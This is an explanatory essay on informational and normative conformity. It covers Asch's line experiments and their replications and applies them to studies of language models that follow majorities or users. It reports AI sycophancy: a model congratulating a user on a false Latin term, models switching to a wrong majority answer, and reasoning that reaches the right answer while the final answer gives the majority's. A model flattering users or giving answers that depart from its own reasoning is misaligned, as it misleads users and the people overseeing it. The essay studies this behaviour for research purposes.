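# Informational and normative conformity in language model answers

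## Two reasons to agree with a majority

In psychology, conformity is "the act of changing one's behavior to match the responses of others" (Cialdini and Goldstein, *Social Influence*, 2004). Psychologists have studied it in people for most of a century. In the last few years, researchers have begun to study it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Conformity in Large Language Models*. They asked a model to name the oldest college in Cambridge, and it correctly answered Peterhouse. When they put the same question in a written conversation where the other participants had all answered King's College, the model answered King's College too. Peterhouse was the model's solo answer, meaning its answer when it has no information about anyone else's. The other participants' identical wrong answers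 were a claimed consensus, meaning a statement in the prompt (the text that a model receives) that several people or models gave a certain answer.

The model may have changed its answer because it took the other answers as evidence. If several people all name King's College, that is some reason to think King's College is right, and anyone unsure of their Cambridge history might sensibly defer to them. Or the model may have learned during training that agreement is well received, in which case it would move towards the group's answer whether or not the group knew anything about Cambridge. The reply is the same either way, so nobody can tell from this one exchange which explanation is true. The model could also have treated the answers as evidence but misjudged their weight, or recognised a famous psychology experiment and reproduced its familiar result.

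### Asch's line experiment

In the famous experiment, reported in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1956) gathered groups of seven to nine male college students in a classroom for what looked like a test of eyesight. The experimenter put up two cards, one with a single vertical line, the standard, and the other with three lines numbered 1 to 3, exactly one of which matched the standard in length. The students called out the number of the matching line in the order they sat. They did this for 18 pairs of cards, which took about 20 minutes.

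Only one student in the room was a real subject. Asch had met the others beforehand, explained the purpose and rehearsed with them. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, the critical trials, they all gave the same wrong answer. They answered the other six correctly, and Asch put two of these first, hoping to make the majority seem trustworthy. The rehearsed students also left the second-to-last seat free so that the subject would hear almost everyone else before he answered. Asch told them to speak clearly and firmly, but not to argue with the subject, stare at him or feign surprise at his answers.

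The majority's mistakes were easy to see. On the first critical trial, the standard was 3 inches long and the majority matched it with a line of 3¾ inches. Their largest errors were 1¾ inches. Asch also had 37 other students judge the lines alone and write their answers down. Thirty-five made no errors on the critical comparisons and the other two made three in total, an accuracy of over 99 per cent. Poor eyesight therefore does not explain why subjects in the group went along with a wrong line on roughly a third of critical trials.

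A subject who hears half a dozen people with normal eyesight contradict him might reasonably wonder whether his own eyes are at fault. Their answers give him information even if he can see the right answer, so we can't conclude that the subjects must have yielded out of embarrassment.

### Two kinds of influence

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that most investigators had used the word "group" carelessly, for many kinds of social influence. They proposed to separate informational social influence, "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", from normative social influence, "an influence to conform with the positive expectations of another". Positive expectations are those that bring good feeling and solidarity when a person meets them, and alienation when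 he does not. "Another" could be one person, a group, or oneself, since people hold expectations about their own conduct.

Deutsch and Gerard added that the two kinds of influence commonly occur together, though either can occur without the other. A person may say things he disbelieves because the people around him believe them. He may also accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with him. Their clearest example of informational influence involves no other person. Suppose someone judges which of two lines in an optical illusion is longer, then learns that a measuring instrument he has always found reliable gives the opposite answer. He may well change his mind, and a desire for approval would be an implausible explanation because an instrument cannot approve of him.

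Deutsch and Gerard thought both informational and normative influence were at work in Asch's classroom. The subject knew that the question had one correct answer, that the others were looking at the same lines, and that they seemed to be trying to get it right. Deutsch and Gerard remarked that if his eyes had been shut, he might have staked his life on the group's unanimous verdict. But he could see the lines, and he had reason to trust both his own sight and the group that contradicted it. He was also face to face with people he often knew, who might laugh at him. Asch's design does not show how much each influence counted, and Deutsch and Gerard ran their own version of the experiment partly to find out what happens when the others cannot see who is answering. Half a century later, Cialdini and Goldstein still described the two motives as conceptually distinct but often hard to separate.

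### Saying it and believing it

There is a related distinction between public compliance and private acceptance. Someone who complies gives the group's answer aloud and keeps his own opinion; someone who accepts comes to hold the group's opinion. (Psychologists also use "compliance" for yielding to a request, such as a salesman's. That is a different sense.)

Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes a study from his doctoral research that separated the two. Seventh-grade pupils received a message about comic books that contradicted their existing attitudes, and then wrote essays giving their own views. Kelman pressed some of them hard to support the message, with strong instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and gave others much more freedom to choose. The pupils under pressure wrote the more conforming essays. But separate questionnaires, from before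 and after, showed that attitudes had changed most among the pupils with more freedom, so the essays alone would have wrongly suggested that pressure changed beliefs more.

Kelman drew a practical test from work like this. He argued that people comply to get a good reaction from someone, so compliance should appear only when that person can observe the behaviour, directly or indirectly. Influence that rests on a source's credibility should persist when nobody is watching. He tested this with recorded interviews about the US Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation, varying whether the speaker seemed powerful (able to control rewards), attractive or credible. The powerful speaker's influence depended on surveillance, but the credible speaker's did not.

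Normative influence does not always lead to compliance, and informational influence does not always lead to acceptance. Kelman added an intermediate process, identification, in which a person really does take on a belief for the sake of a relationship with whoever holds it, but keeps it only while that relationship is in mind. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, found similar complications when he interviewed his subjects afterwards. Some who yielded had quickly decided "I am wrong, they are right", which is acceptance. Others said they had yielded so as not to spoil his results, which is compliance, although they were obliging the experimenter rather than the majority. Some subjects who never yielded had come to believe that the majority was correct, but kept dissenting because they felt bound to report what they saw, so their answers did not show that their beliefs had changed.

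### How a language model comes to have an answer

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text from books, websites and other sources, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model learns facts this way, because facts help it predict sentences about, for example, Cambridge colleges. It also learns habits of human conversation, because much of the text consists of people talking to each other, often in agreement.

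At this stage developers have a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. They then train it on examples of instructions with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. Preference training usually follows. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, raters (people or other AI systems) pick the one they prefer, and the developers adjust the model to make answers of that kind more likely. They often do this by training a second model to predict the raters' choices and using its scores as a reward. Developers also train many recent models on mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check, so that the reward for those problems depends on whether the answer is correct.

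A well-known hazard of preference training is that it can teach a model to agree with users. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so the raters whose choices train the model may favour an answer that agrees with them over one that corrects them. A model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear is called sycophancy. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for the Latin term that means "word for word" and says they firmly believe it must be "Literalis". The model congratulates the user on being correct, although the term is "verbatim".

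Sycophancy could explain why a model follows a majority, although the two behaviours differ in whom the model agrees with. A user reads the answer and may reward it. The other participants in a Cambridge quiz are third parties, and Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) point out in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that the model gains nothing from their approval. This is a fair reason not to equate the two behaviours, but they may still be connected, because a habit of agreeing that began with users could spread to any speaker in the prompt.

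### A majority made of text

Asch's subject was in a room full of people, whereas a model receives the instructions, the question and the other answers together in one sequence of tokens. In another prompt, Zhu and colleagues first tell the model that it is one of the participants in an experiment. They then give a multiple-choice question about neural networks, followed by a line for each earlier participant, all of whom chose option B, before the model's turn to answer. In a shorter version, an organiser announces that all the previous participants chose B.

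Those lines usually don't come from real participants. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, the seven participants are scripted. Each gives a letter without a reason, and none sees the model's reply. Outside the laboratory, the other answers may be real, for instance when several AI agents work on a task together and read each other's output, but they still reach the model as text.

This makes the terms from human research awkward to apply to language models. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, still define the terms by motive: participants in a discussion conform informationally when they want to judge accurately, and normatively when they want to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) instead bases the two labels on whether the model itself prefers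 the words that the participants put forward, which is very different from what Deutsch and Gerard meant.

It seems safer to define the terms by what the answer depends on, because this does not require deciding whether a model wants anything. Informational influence means accepting what others say as evidence about what is true, so a majority should have more influence when that evidence is better. Normative influence means moving towards others' answers because they expect or reward agreement, whatever the evidence. For a model, any such reward would normally have come during training, and the expectation would have to show in the wording of the prompt.

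### Why the reason matters

Suppose the six people who said King's College had all copied the answer from the same faulty guidebook. Someone who had deferred to them because their answers seemed like evidence should now mostly stop, since six copied answers are no better evidence than the guidebook itself. Deutsch and Gerard hypothesized more generally that the more a person doubts that others have judged correctly, the less informational influence those others should have, though they had no data on this. If a model defers for this reason, its users can correct it by supplying better information about the sources, such as their track record or whether they worked independently.

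None of that would change a habit of agreeing. The model could accurately repeat the news about the guidebook and still answer King's College. To fix it, the developers would have to change the training, or whoever runs the system would have to hide the other answers until the model had given its own.

Using the wrong remedy also does harm. Majorities are often right, and a model that defers to good evidence is behaving sensibly. If developers mistook this for servility and trained it away, the model would keep making errors even when better-informed sources contradicted it. If a model instead agrees only out of habit, it misleads anyone who counts answers. People who run several models on one question often do so because independent judgments can expose each other's mistakes, but a model that agrees out of habit adds a vote without adding evidence, as Soffer and colleagues observe of conforming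 agents in general. A model may also agree for both reasons, in which case better information about the sources would remove only part of its tendency to follow them.

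## How well Asch's findings have held up

Disputes about Asch's experiment are usually about whether other researchers get a similar result when they repeat it, or about what the result shows. Some people see a weakness for going along with groups, for example, while others see a surprising readiness to contradict them. Seventy years of repetitions have more or less established that the effect exists, but its cause is still unsettled. The cause matters more to anyone who wants to learn about language models from the experiment.

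### What Asch found

In Asch's 1956 monograph, 123 subjects from three American colleges got an average of 4.41 of the 12 critical trials wrong, or 36.8 per cent. Asch counted an answer as an error if it matched the majority's or was wrong in the same direction, so subjects may have given the majority's exact answer somewhat less often.

Many texts give about 32 per cent instead. That figure comes from a chapter Asch published in 1951, when he had results for only 50 subjects. *Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) describes the chapter as the initial results of the programme that the monograph covered in full. Both figures are correct for their own samples, but writers mix them up. For example, *Conformity*, an open textbook chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, gives the 32 per cent figure for the 123 subjects.

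The average error rate of a third is a poor description of any particular subject, because subjects varied very widely. Of the 123 subjects, 29 made no errors, which was the most common score, and six made an error on every critical trial. About a quarter made eight or more errors. The median was three errors, well below the mean, because a minority who yielded often pulled the mean up.

The error rate also depended on which lines were on the cards. Only 17 per cent of subjects erred on the first critical trial, but over 54 per cent did on the fourth. Asch showed the whole series twice without telling anyone, and on four of the six comparisons the error rate hardly changed the second time, so repetition does not seem to have worn subjects down. He concluded that the majority had a large effect but that the lines had a larger one, since most answers were still correct.

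### Four decades of repetitions

Bond and Smith collected 133 experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. Ninety-seven of the experiments were American. In every experiment, one adult faced a unanimous and wrong majority on a line-matching task. In 94 of them, the majority were confederates, people secretly working for the experimenter, who sat in the room as in Asch's classroom. The other 39 put subjects in separate booths and gave them false reports of the others' answers.

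Across all 133 experiments, subjects erred on an average of 29 per cent of critical trials, with averages for individual experiments ranging from 0 to 60 per cent. In the strict replications, which used confederates and exactly Asch's lines, the figure was 25 per cent. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, put the number of strict replications at 44. Bond and Smith give 44 as the number of American studies that used confederates and either Asch's lines or lightly modified ones, so it is a little uncertain which studies the 25 per cent covers.

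A result of 25 per cent may not contradict Asch's 37, because people differ so much in this experiment that any single run is imprecise. Bond and Smith calculated a margin of plus or minus 10 percentage points for one of Asch's early experiments, and warned that an exact repetition could easily differ by that much. But chance is a less convincing explanation for a lower average over dozens of studies. The typical effect seems to be smaller than the one Asch reported, but still far above the error rate of people judging alone.

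Part of the difference comes from when the studies were done. In the American studies, conformity fell steadily from the 1950s onwards. Bond and Smith found no sign of the pattern suggested by the psychologist Knud Larsen, in which conformity dropped among the rebellious students of the Vietnam years and recovered when students turned back to their careers. A straight decline fitted the data just as well.

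Bond and Smith found that culture predicted conformity better than the size of the majority did. They used each of three international surveys of values to place countries on a scale from individualist, where people tend to put personal goals first, to collectivist, where they give more weight to their group's goals. By all three measures, conformity was higher in the collectivist countries. Bond and Smith were uneasy about the word "conformity" because, they suggested, people in a culture that prizes harmony might call it tact to agree aloud while privately disagreeing.

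That reading makes the behaviour normative, and Bond and Smith generally assumed that people who yield in Asch's task are complying without believing. By Kelman's test for compliance, such people should yield less when the majority cannot find out their answers, but Bond and Smith found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against a normative explanation, because only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers, and those may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, the result shows that a large body of data on how often people conform can fail to establish why they do.

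A statistical model using eight features of the American experiments, including the size of the majority, the proportion of women and the year, explained less than a fifth of the variation in their results. Bond and Smith suspected that some subjects had seen through the deception, which is hard to keep up.

### The British failure

The best-known failure to replicate Asch's findings came from Britain in 1980. Perrin and Spencer repeated the experiment with engineering, mathematics and chemistry students, who went along with the majority in one of 396 trials, according to *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović, 2019). Perrin and Spencer called the Asch effect "a child of its time". They argued that American students had reason to avoid standing out in the early 1950s, when Senator McCarthy was hunting for communists, but that three decades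 later universities encouraged students to question things.

Other researchers soon replied with data. According to Bond and Smith, Vine in Britain and Doms and van Avermaet in Belgium both reported conformity at about Asch's level in 1981, and the Belgian paper's title called it "a timeless phenomenon". Abrams and colleagues found conformity among British students again in 1990. But Nicholson, Cole and Rocklin (1985) found a low level in Britain and a slightly higher one in the United States, though the difference could have been due to chance. They suggested that the Falklands war had made Britain more cohesive since Perrin and Spencer's study. Lalancette and Standing (1990) found no conformity among Canadian students, using a variant of the task.

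Bond and Smith pointed out that researchers proposed explanations such as McCarthyism and the Falklands War only after seeing the results, and that nobody had measured whether the subjects felt more cohesive or more afraid of dissent.

Perrin and Spencer also tested young offenders on probation, with probation officers as the majority. *Studies of conformity* (2019), a set of teaching notes from Psychology Rocks, reports that these subjects conformed at about Asch's level. Unemployed young men of West Indian background also conformed much more than the white students. All of these groups lived in the same country at the same time, so the national mood cannot by itself explain the near-zero result among the students.

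We cannot tell from the two rates alone why the groups differed. Engineering students may trust their own judgment of a length more than most people do, which would reduce informational influence. The gap could also come from stronger normative influence on the young men on probation, who had obvious reasons not to annoy their probation officers.

### A majority that means it

Some confederates in these experiments act stiffly, and some are more convincing than others, which makes it hard to compare results between laboratories. *Asch's "conformity study" without the confederates* (Jarrett, 2010) describes how Mori and Arai did without them. Japanese students in groups of four wore polarising glasses like those for 3-D films and looked at the same display, but one student in each group had different filters and saw a different line as the match. The other three therefore contradicted this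 student sincerely. Everyone answered aloud, and the student with the different filters always answered third.

Women in that position made 3.44 errors in 12 critical trials, or 29 per cent. The men were not swayed.

Mori and Arai tested 104 students in groups of four, with one student in each group in the minority. Of these 26 people, 16 were women and 10 were men, according to Franzen and Mader. Ten men are far too few to show that Japanese men don't conform. Mori and Arai thought it might matter that their participants knew one another, while Asch's subjects had faced strangers. However, Asch wrote that subjects at one of his three colleges were often acquaintances and sometimes friends of the majority, and their error rate, 33 per cent, did not differ significantly from the rates at the other two. Mori and Arai's study is more valuable for its method, which shows that an honest majority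 can also produce conformity, at least among women.

### The same average from different people

Ušto and colleagues went back to using confederates, testing political science students in Sarajevo with five confederates and 12 critical trials each. They counted an answer as conforming only if the student chose the same line as the majority. They excluded students who knew of Asch's experiment or could not recall what they had been told about the majority's ethnic origin, which left 76 subjects. They report an overall conformity rate of 35.4 per cent, but their count of 303 conforming answers out of a possible 912 gives 33.2 per cent.

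Even the corrected figure is an average of three different conditions. The conformity rate was 52 per cent when the experimenter presented the confederates as Bosniaks, like the subject, and 16 per cent when he presented the same confederates as Serbs. Only the 21 subjects who heard nothing about anyone's ethnicity were in a situation like Asch's, and their rate was 35.3 per cent.

The overall rate is close to Asch's, but the people behind it were not distributed in the same way:

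| Wrong answers in 12 critical trials | Asch, 123 subjects | Ušto and colleagues, 76 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 41% |
| 1 to 3 | 28% | 22% |
| 4 to 7 | 20% | 7% |
| 8 to 11 | 24% | 12% |
| All 12 | 5% | 18% |

The average rate of conformity in the Sarajevo experiment was similar to Asch's, but individual subjects behaved differently. Asch's subjects were spread fairly evenly between never conforming and always conforming, while well over half of those in Sarajevo did one or the other. Some of that difference comes from mixing three conditions, but in the in-group condition alone, seven of the 25 subjects never conformed and nine always did.

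### Paying for correct answers

The largest recent replication took place at the University of Bern in 2021. Franzen and Mader recruited 210 students and kept 202. The eight they dropped included three who had recognised the experiment or suspected confederates. Each student judged ten sets of lines in a group with five confederates, one of whom answered after the student. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of the sets. All the students received 20 Swiss francs for coming, and about half could earn another franc for each correct judgment.

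Without the extra payment, subjects erred on an average of 33 per cent of critical trials (1.97 of six). The error rate ranged from 10 per cent on the easiest trial to 47 per cent on the hardest. With the payment, the average fell to 25 per cent (1.47 of six).

The replication that paid subjects a franc for each correct answer comes closer than the others to testing why people conform. A subject who sees the right line but names the wrong one to avoid looking foolish loses a franc by doing so, and should therefore conform less when paid. A subject who sincerely believes the group is right has no reason to change his answer for money. The drop of eight points therefore suggests that some of the conforming answers came from people who knew better. The remaining 25 per cent may be sincere mistakes, or the subjects may have cared more about avoiding embarrassment than about earning a franc.

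Earlier studies of payment, several of which Franzen and Mader review, disagree. Fujita and Mori paid subjects individually and saw conformity disappear, but they had only ten subjects in that condition. Bhanot and Williamson asked 391 people trivia questions online, showed them the most popular answer each time, and found that people chose it more often when a correct answer was worth more. The two results need not conflict, because someone who can see the right line earns the money by ignoring the group, while someone who doesn't know a trivia answer may earn more by following it. Baron and colleagues found a similar split in the 1990s. When accuracy mattered more, conformity fell on easy tasks and rose on hard ones.

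The students in Bern also answered five yes-or-no questions about politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power. In some groups the confederates said yes to the first question and no to the other four, and in the others they did the reverse. On trade unions, 72 per cent of subjects said yes when the confederates had said yes, compared with 29 per cent when the confederates had said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

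Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and remark on how close it is to the result with lines, but the two figures measure different things. The error rate on lines compares the answers of people who heard a wrong majority with the correct answer, which almost everyone finds when alone. The political figure is the difference between two groups who heard majorities on opposite sides, and nobody answered the questions alone. If both majorities had the same effect, each moved opinion by about 19 points. The experiment is still strong evidence that a handful of strangers can shift what people say about politics, but it gives no reason to think that they do so at the same rate as with lines.

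### Conformity or independence?

Critics have long complained that textbooks emphasise Asch's evidence of conformity and neglect his evidence of independence. Friend, Rafferty and Bramel surveyed textbooks in 1990 and found that they typically stressed conformity. Harford (2015), in *The truth about our norm core*, reports that this emphasis had grown when Friend updated the work. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, summarises Richard Griggs's later study of 20 current introductory texts. Fourteen gave the share of answers that followed the majority, and one gave the larger share that did not. Sixteen mentioned that about 75 per cent of subjects yielded at least once, but none mentioned that 95 per cent defied the majority at least once.

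In *Manufacturing Pessimism*, Lönnqvist (2026) argues that journals, the media and teaching all reward gloomy findings about human nature, and that institutions then use these findings because they seem to call for experts to correct people. He treats Asch as one of the milder cases, involving selective emphasis but no fabrication, and adds that informational influence, as well as fear of disapproval, could explain conformity in the task. He also found that chapters on conformity, prejudice, aggression and similar topics in three social psychology textbooks took up nearly four times as many pages as those on helping and cooperation.

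The page count supports his general thesis more than it supports the complaint about Asch. The count classes conformity as negative from the start, and a long chapter on conformity could still describe Asch fairly. Griggs's figures are better evidence for the complaint, and they show a one-sided choice of numbers.

Still, textbooks have some reason to emphasise conformity. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, calls the 76 per cent who yielded at least once a high figure, given that people judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. That is the right comparison, because 63 per cent correct is a steep fall from over 99 per cent, even though it is still a majority. A fair textbook would give the 76 and 63 per cent figures along with the score of people judging alone.

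Nor would better textbooks answer the question of motive, since the subjects whom Asch interviewed gave quite different reasons for the same answer.

### What a rate can tell us about a model

*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) covers 48 articles published since 2004, in settings from classrooms to virtual reality. It concludes that the effect is robust enough to need no further demonstration, but that its causes still need definitive explanations. It seems reasonable to start from the same position with language models. Majorities change people's answers, but how much depends heavily on who the people are and what they are judging.

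Estimates of the effect's size should be compared with care, because researchers count conformity in different ways. Capuano and Chekroun list the 33 per cent from Bern beside 59 per cent from Sarajevo and nearly 83 per cent from an American study of punishments for sexual harassment. The first figure is a share of answers, while the other two are shares of people who conformed at least once, which tend to rise with the number of trials. A model that answers hundreds of questions will almost certainly follow a wrong majority at least once, so only the share of answers is worth comparing.

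Counting every answer that matches a wrong majority as conformity can inflate the rate if the questions are hard. People judging Asch's lines alone rarely made errors, so the majority caused nearly every error in his group trials. A model asked about obscure history will get some questions wrong with no majority in the prompt, and sometimes its wrong answer will be the same one the majority gives.

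If a model follows a wrong majority on, say, 35 per cent of questions, that is weak evidence that it conforms as people do. The human average has ranged from 0 to 60 per cent, so many models would match some group of people. The human average also combines individuals who never yield with others who always do, whereas a single model's 35 per cent would have to come from differences between questions or prompts.

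A match with the conformity rate of Asch's subjects would not reveal why a model conforms. Two models could each adopt a wrong majority's answer on 35 questions out of 100. One might do so on the 35 where it was least sure of its solo answer, because it treats the other answers as evidence. The other might do so on the 35 where the prompt describes the group as friendly and eager to agree. Both would match Asch's subjects equally well, despite the different causes.

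## What yielding to pressure means for a language model

A language model may not want approval, so a test for normative influence has to look at what the model's answer depends on. However, according to *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, social pressure has no meaningful analogue in a model.

That gives up too much. A model's answer may depend on a sentence telling it that colleagues will see how it voted. An experimenter can find out by changing that sentence and nothing else, which suggests a functional definition:

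*An answer is normatively influenced to the extent that it changes with cues about approval or expectation while the evidence about the truth stays fixed.*

A cue about approval or expectation is any wording about how others will receive the answer, such as a statement that votes are recorded by name or that the group hopes to be unanimous. Evidence is any information that bears on which answer is correct, such as how many people gave an answer and how often they have been right before.

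Suppose six participants say that King's College is the oldest college in Cambridge. A model then chooses King's over Peterhouse 60 per cent of the time if the ballot is secret and 75 per cent of the time if it is named. Researchers often measure such changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. The change here is ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.69, so the odds have doubled. A rise from 95 to just over 97 per cent would also double them. The change in log-odds measures the normative influence of naming the ballot. To measure informational influence, the experimenter would keep the ballot the same and change the evidence, for instance by revealing that all six participants had used the same guidebook.

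In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to sycophancy. They treated the probabilities a model states as behaviour and assumed nothing about its inner states. They asked models to estimate how likely something was, such as a negotiation ending in a certain way. The prompt contained no opinion, a named third person's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. They measured sycophancy as how much more the estimate shifted for the user than for the third person. GPT-4o mini's estimate moved by 0.40 in log-odds when the user gave the opinion, but it also moved by 0.32 when the third person did.

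This subtraction works only if a user is no better a source than a stranger. Atwell and colleagues also suspected that quoting a single outsider hints at what the user thinks. If so, some of the 0.32 is also sycophancy. Changing the speaker changes both the evidence and the prospect of approval, but the functional definition requires that only the prospect of approval change.

### From a changed answer to a learned pressure

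If a model's answer does change with such a cue, the argument that it has learned a pressure to agree runs as follows:

1. The two prompts differ only in a cue about approval or expectation.
2. The cue is not evidence about which answer is correct.
3. The model's answers differ by more than chance would produce.
4. The prompt does not tell the model, even by implication, to seek approval.
5. If evidence, chance and instructions do not explain the difference, a learned tendency to agree where agreement is welcome does.
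6. Therefore the model has such a tendency.

An experiment by Bito and colleagues shows how hard it is to satisfy all the premises. Their prompt tells the model that it is "agent_00" in a meeting of 20, which will vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It gives the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that several other people prefer the other. One sentence then makes the ballot either named or secret. Further versions of the named ballot vary whether the vote counts towards a performance review, or whether the other people are regular team-mates or temporary collaborators.

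The ballot version nearly satisfies premise 1, since only one sentence changes. But changing the sentence's meaning also changes its wording, and a model may react to the wording. Experimenters can reduce this risk by writing each version in several ways.

Premise 2 is more difficult. The prompt about regular team-mates describes them as people the model has worked with before, and that experience would normally show how far to trust them. Deutsch and Gerard recognised this problem in a footnote. They expected people generally to trust fellow group members' judgments more than other people's, having seen the members be right and having confidence in their motives. They expected an exception only when the members had no history together and everyone was plainly able and willing to judge correctly. The ballot sentence is a cleaner cue because it gives very little information about how well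 the others judge fruit.

As for premise 3, Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but they set five of their six models to a temperature of 0 or 0.1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and at such low settings the repeats are nearly identical. These repeats show that a model responds reliably to one prompt, but not that it would respond the same way to a different prompt with the same meaning.

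Premise 4 looks the weakest. The prompt casts the model as someone with a name, colleagues and sometimes a performance review. A model that plays this role well might vote as a cautious employee would, even if it doesn't tend to seek approval when answering as itself.

Premise 5 omits the possibility that a model may treat a cue as evidence even when it is worthless as evidence. For instance, the model might take a named ballot as a sign that the others had thought harder about their answers. That would be a mistake about how much the others know, unrelated to approval. The word "learned" adds little to the premise, since almost everything a model does with a prompt comes from its training. To establish a tendency, researchers would need to find the same change across many questions and kinds of cue.

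### Four explanations

A model that adopts a majority's answer may be treating the other answers as evidence. If so, it gives them about as much weight as they deserve, and better evidence should move it further. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this prediction in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* with four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took exam questions that the models answered correctly alone and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave a higher past accuracy for its source. They were wrong to do so only in hindsight. As Shapira and colleagues argue, a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because the model does not know the correct answer in advance.

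The second explanation is a learned habit of agreeing. The functional definition is meant to detect this habit, but it would miss a model that agreed with every majority, whether it answered in private or in public, because cues about approval would not change its answers. The only sign of the habit would be that the model's answers did not depend on the quality of the evidence, as in the guidebook example.

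A third possibility is misweighting evidence, where the model treats the answers as evidence but gives them too much or too little weight, and would do so even if nobody's approval were at stake. Shapira and colleagues ran an experiment in which the wrong answer came from a lookup tool that the model itself had called, a setup close to Deutsch and Gerard's example of the measuring instrument. The models followed the tool more often than a user's stated belief. Most models followed the answer nearly as often when the user merely reported that the tool had given it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model is sycophantic about facts when it gives a user's assertion more weight than the evidence justifies.

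In two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, they also identified 1,000 internal numbers, out of billions, that contributed to agreement with mistaken users, and set them to zero. The models then gave way to users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. Their performance on general tests hardly changed. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 numbers were the same. Repeating the original search with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85 per cent. Deferring to a user and accepting a good correction therefore seem to depend partly on the same internal numbers.

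Even so, the excess weight may have a social origin. Training that rewarded agreement could have made a model give too much weight to whatever users assert. Under the functional definition, that model would still count as misweighting evidence, because the definition concerns what the answer depends on now, regardless of how the model was trained.

Finally, the model may be following an implied instruction or role. It may treat the prompt as a request to go along with the group, act like an ordinary person in a meeting, or reproduce Asch's result. It would then resemble Asch's subjects who yielded to avoid spoiling his experiment.

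A model may do several of these things at once, and the mixture may vary from one question to the next.

### Hard cases

Bito and colleagues chose a vote about fruit because neither fruit is the correct answer. But if the aim is to display something the group will like, two colleagues' preferences are useful information, and a considerate member could sensibly follow them even in a secret ballot. Those preferences stay the same in a named ballot, so any extra agreement there fits the functional definition. Four of the six models agreed more under the named ballot. This need not be a fault, since a model that gives way over fruit has not told anyone anything false.

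Even a question of taste can involve evidence. Five of the six models gave the same answer as the other people more often when the prompt said that those people had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting.

The majority can make an answer correct when the question is about a convention. If everyone on a project calls a certain file "the ledger", that is its name. *Majority rules* (Mercier and Morin, 2019) reviews how people use majorities as information, so it concentrates on experiments in which some answers are more accurate than others and sets aside arbitrary conventions. Young children may be sensitive to something like this difference. In a study listed by Capuano and Chekroun, 250 four- and five-year-olds preferred the majority's answer more strongly in a language task than in a task about causes.

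A person who learns what others expect him to call the file has also learned its name. An experimenter therefore cannot change the expectation while holding the evidence fixed, so the functional definition does not apply. Tests of normative influence need questions whose answers don't depend on what people agree to say.

This is a problem for *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity*, which asks models to choose the best word for a blank in a sentence, because a word's suitability depends partly on what other people would write. When ten other participants chose a word that the model sometimes chose alone, the model's rate of choosing it rose by 49 percentage points on average. The rise was 30 points for words that the model had never chosen alone but that were close in meaning to its top choice, and zero for words far from it in meaning. The paper describes agreement on words the model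 had never chosen alone as closer to normative influence. But its prompts never varied approval or expectation, so they could not reveal normative influence in the functional sense. The pattern also fits a model that weighs evidence, because a near-synonym is easier to accept as a reasonable answer.

A user's insistence is difficult to handle because it is evidence, but usually weak evidence. People are generally right more often when they are sure than when they are guessing. Even "Are you sure?" may carry a little information, if people ask it more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. A model can reasonably become slightly less confident in reply. Abandoning an answer it had good reason to give is unreasonable, but the change alone does not show whether the model was seeking approval or overestimating how likely the user was to be right.

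Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a stated opinion and an empty challenge such as "Are you sure?" act through different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A few heads pick up the stated opinion early and bias the model's search for an answer. Disabling them greatly reduced sycophancy and left accuracy largely intact. The heads involved in the challenge suppressed the original correct answer. Fixing one kind of yielding may therefore leave the other in place. The location of the heads does not show whether either kind depends on approval.

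Changing the audience is a more direct test. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A user's mistaken claim affected the answers about equally in both cases, which is evidence that being seen by the user did not exert normative influence on those models.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which creates another hard case. Suppose the reasoning arrives at Peterhouse but the final answer is King's College. The mismatch shows that the model was able to find the right college, but not why it named the wrong one. Although this looks like public compliance, with the reasoning as the private opinion, the reasoning is also text that the model generated, and it may leave out whatever produced the answer.

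The rest of the reasoning may help explain the mismatch. It may include the point that six people disagree and probably know better, which would make the model like Asch's subjects who decided that they must be wrong. Or it may include the point that the exercise seems to call for the group's answer, which would suggest that the model is following an implied instruction. If the reasoning includes no explanation, the experimenter has to go back to changing the prompt. A mismatch that disappears when the ballot is secret suggests normative influence, while one that disappears when the prompt describes the six people as unreliable suggests that the model was treating their answers as evidence.

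### Objections to the two-way division

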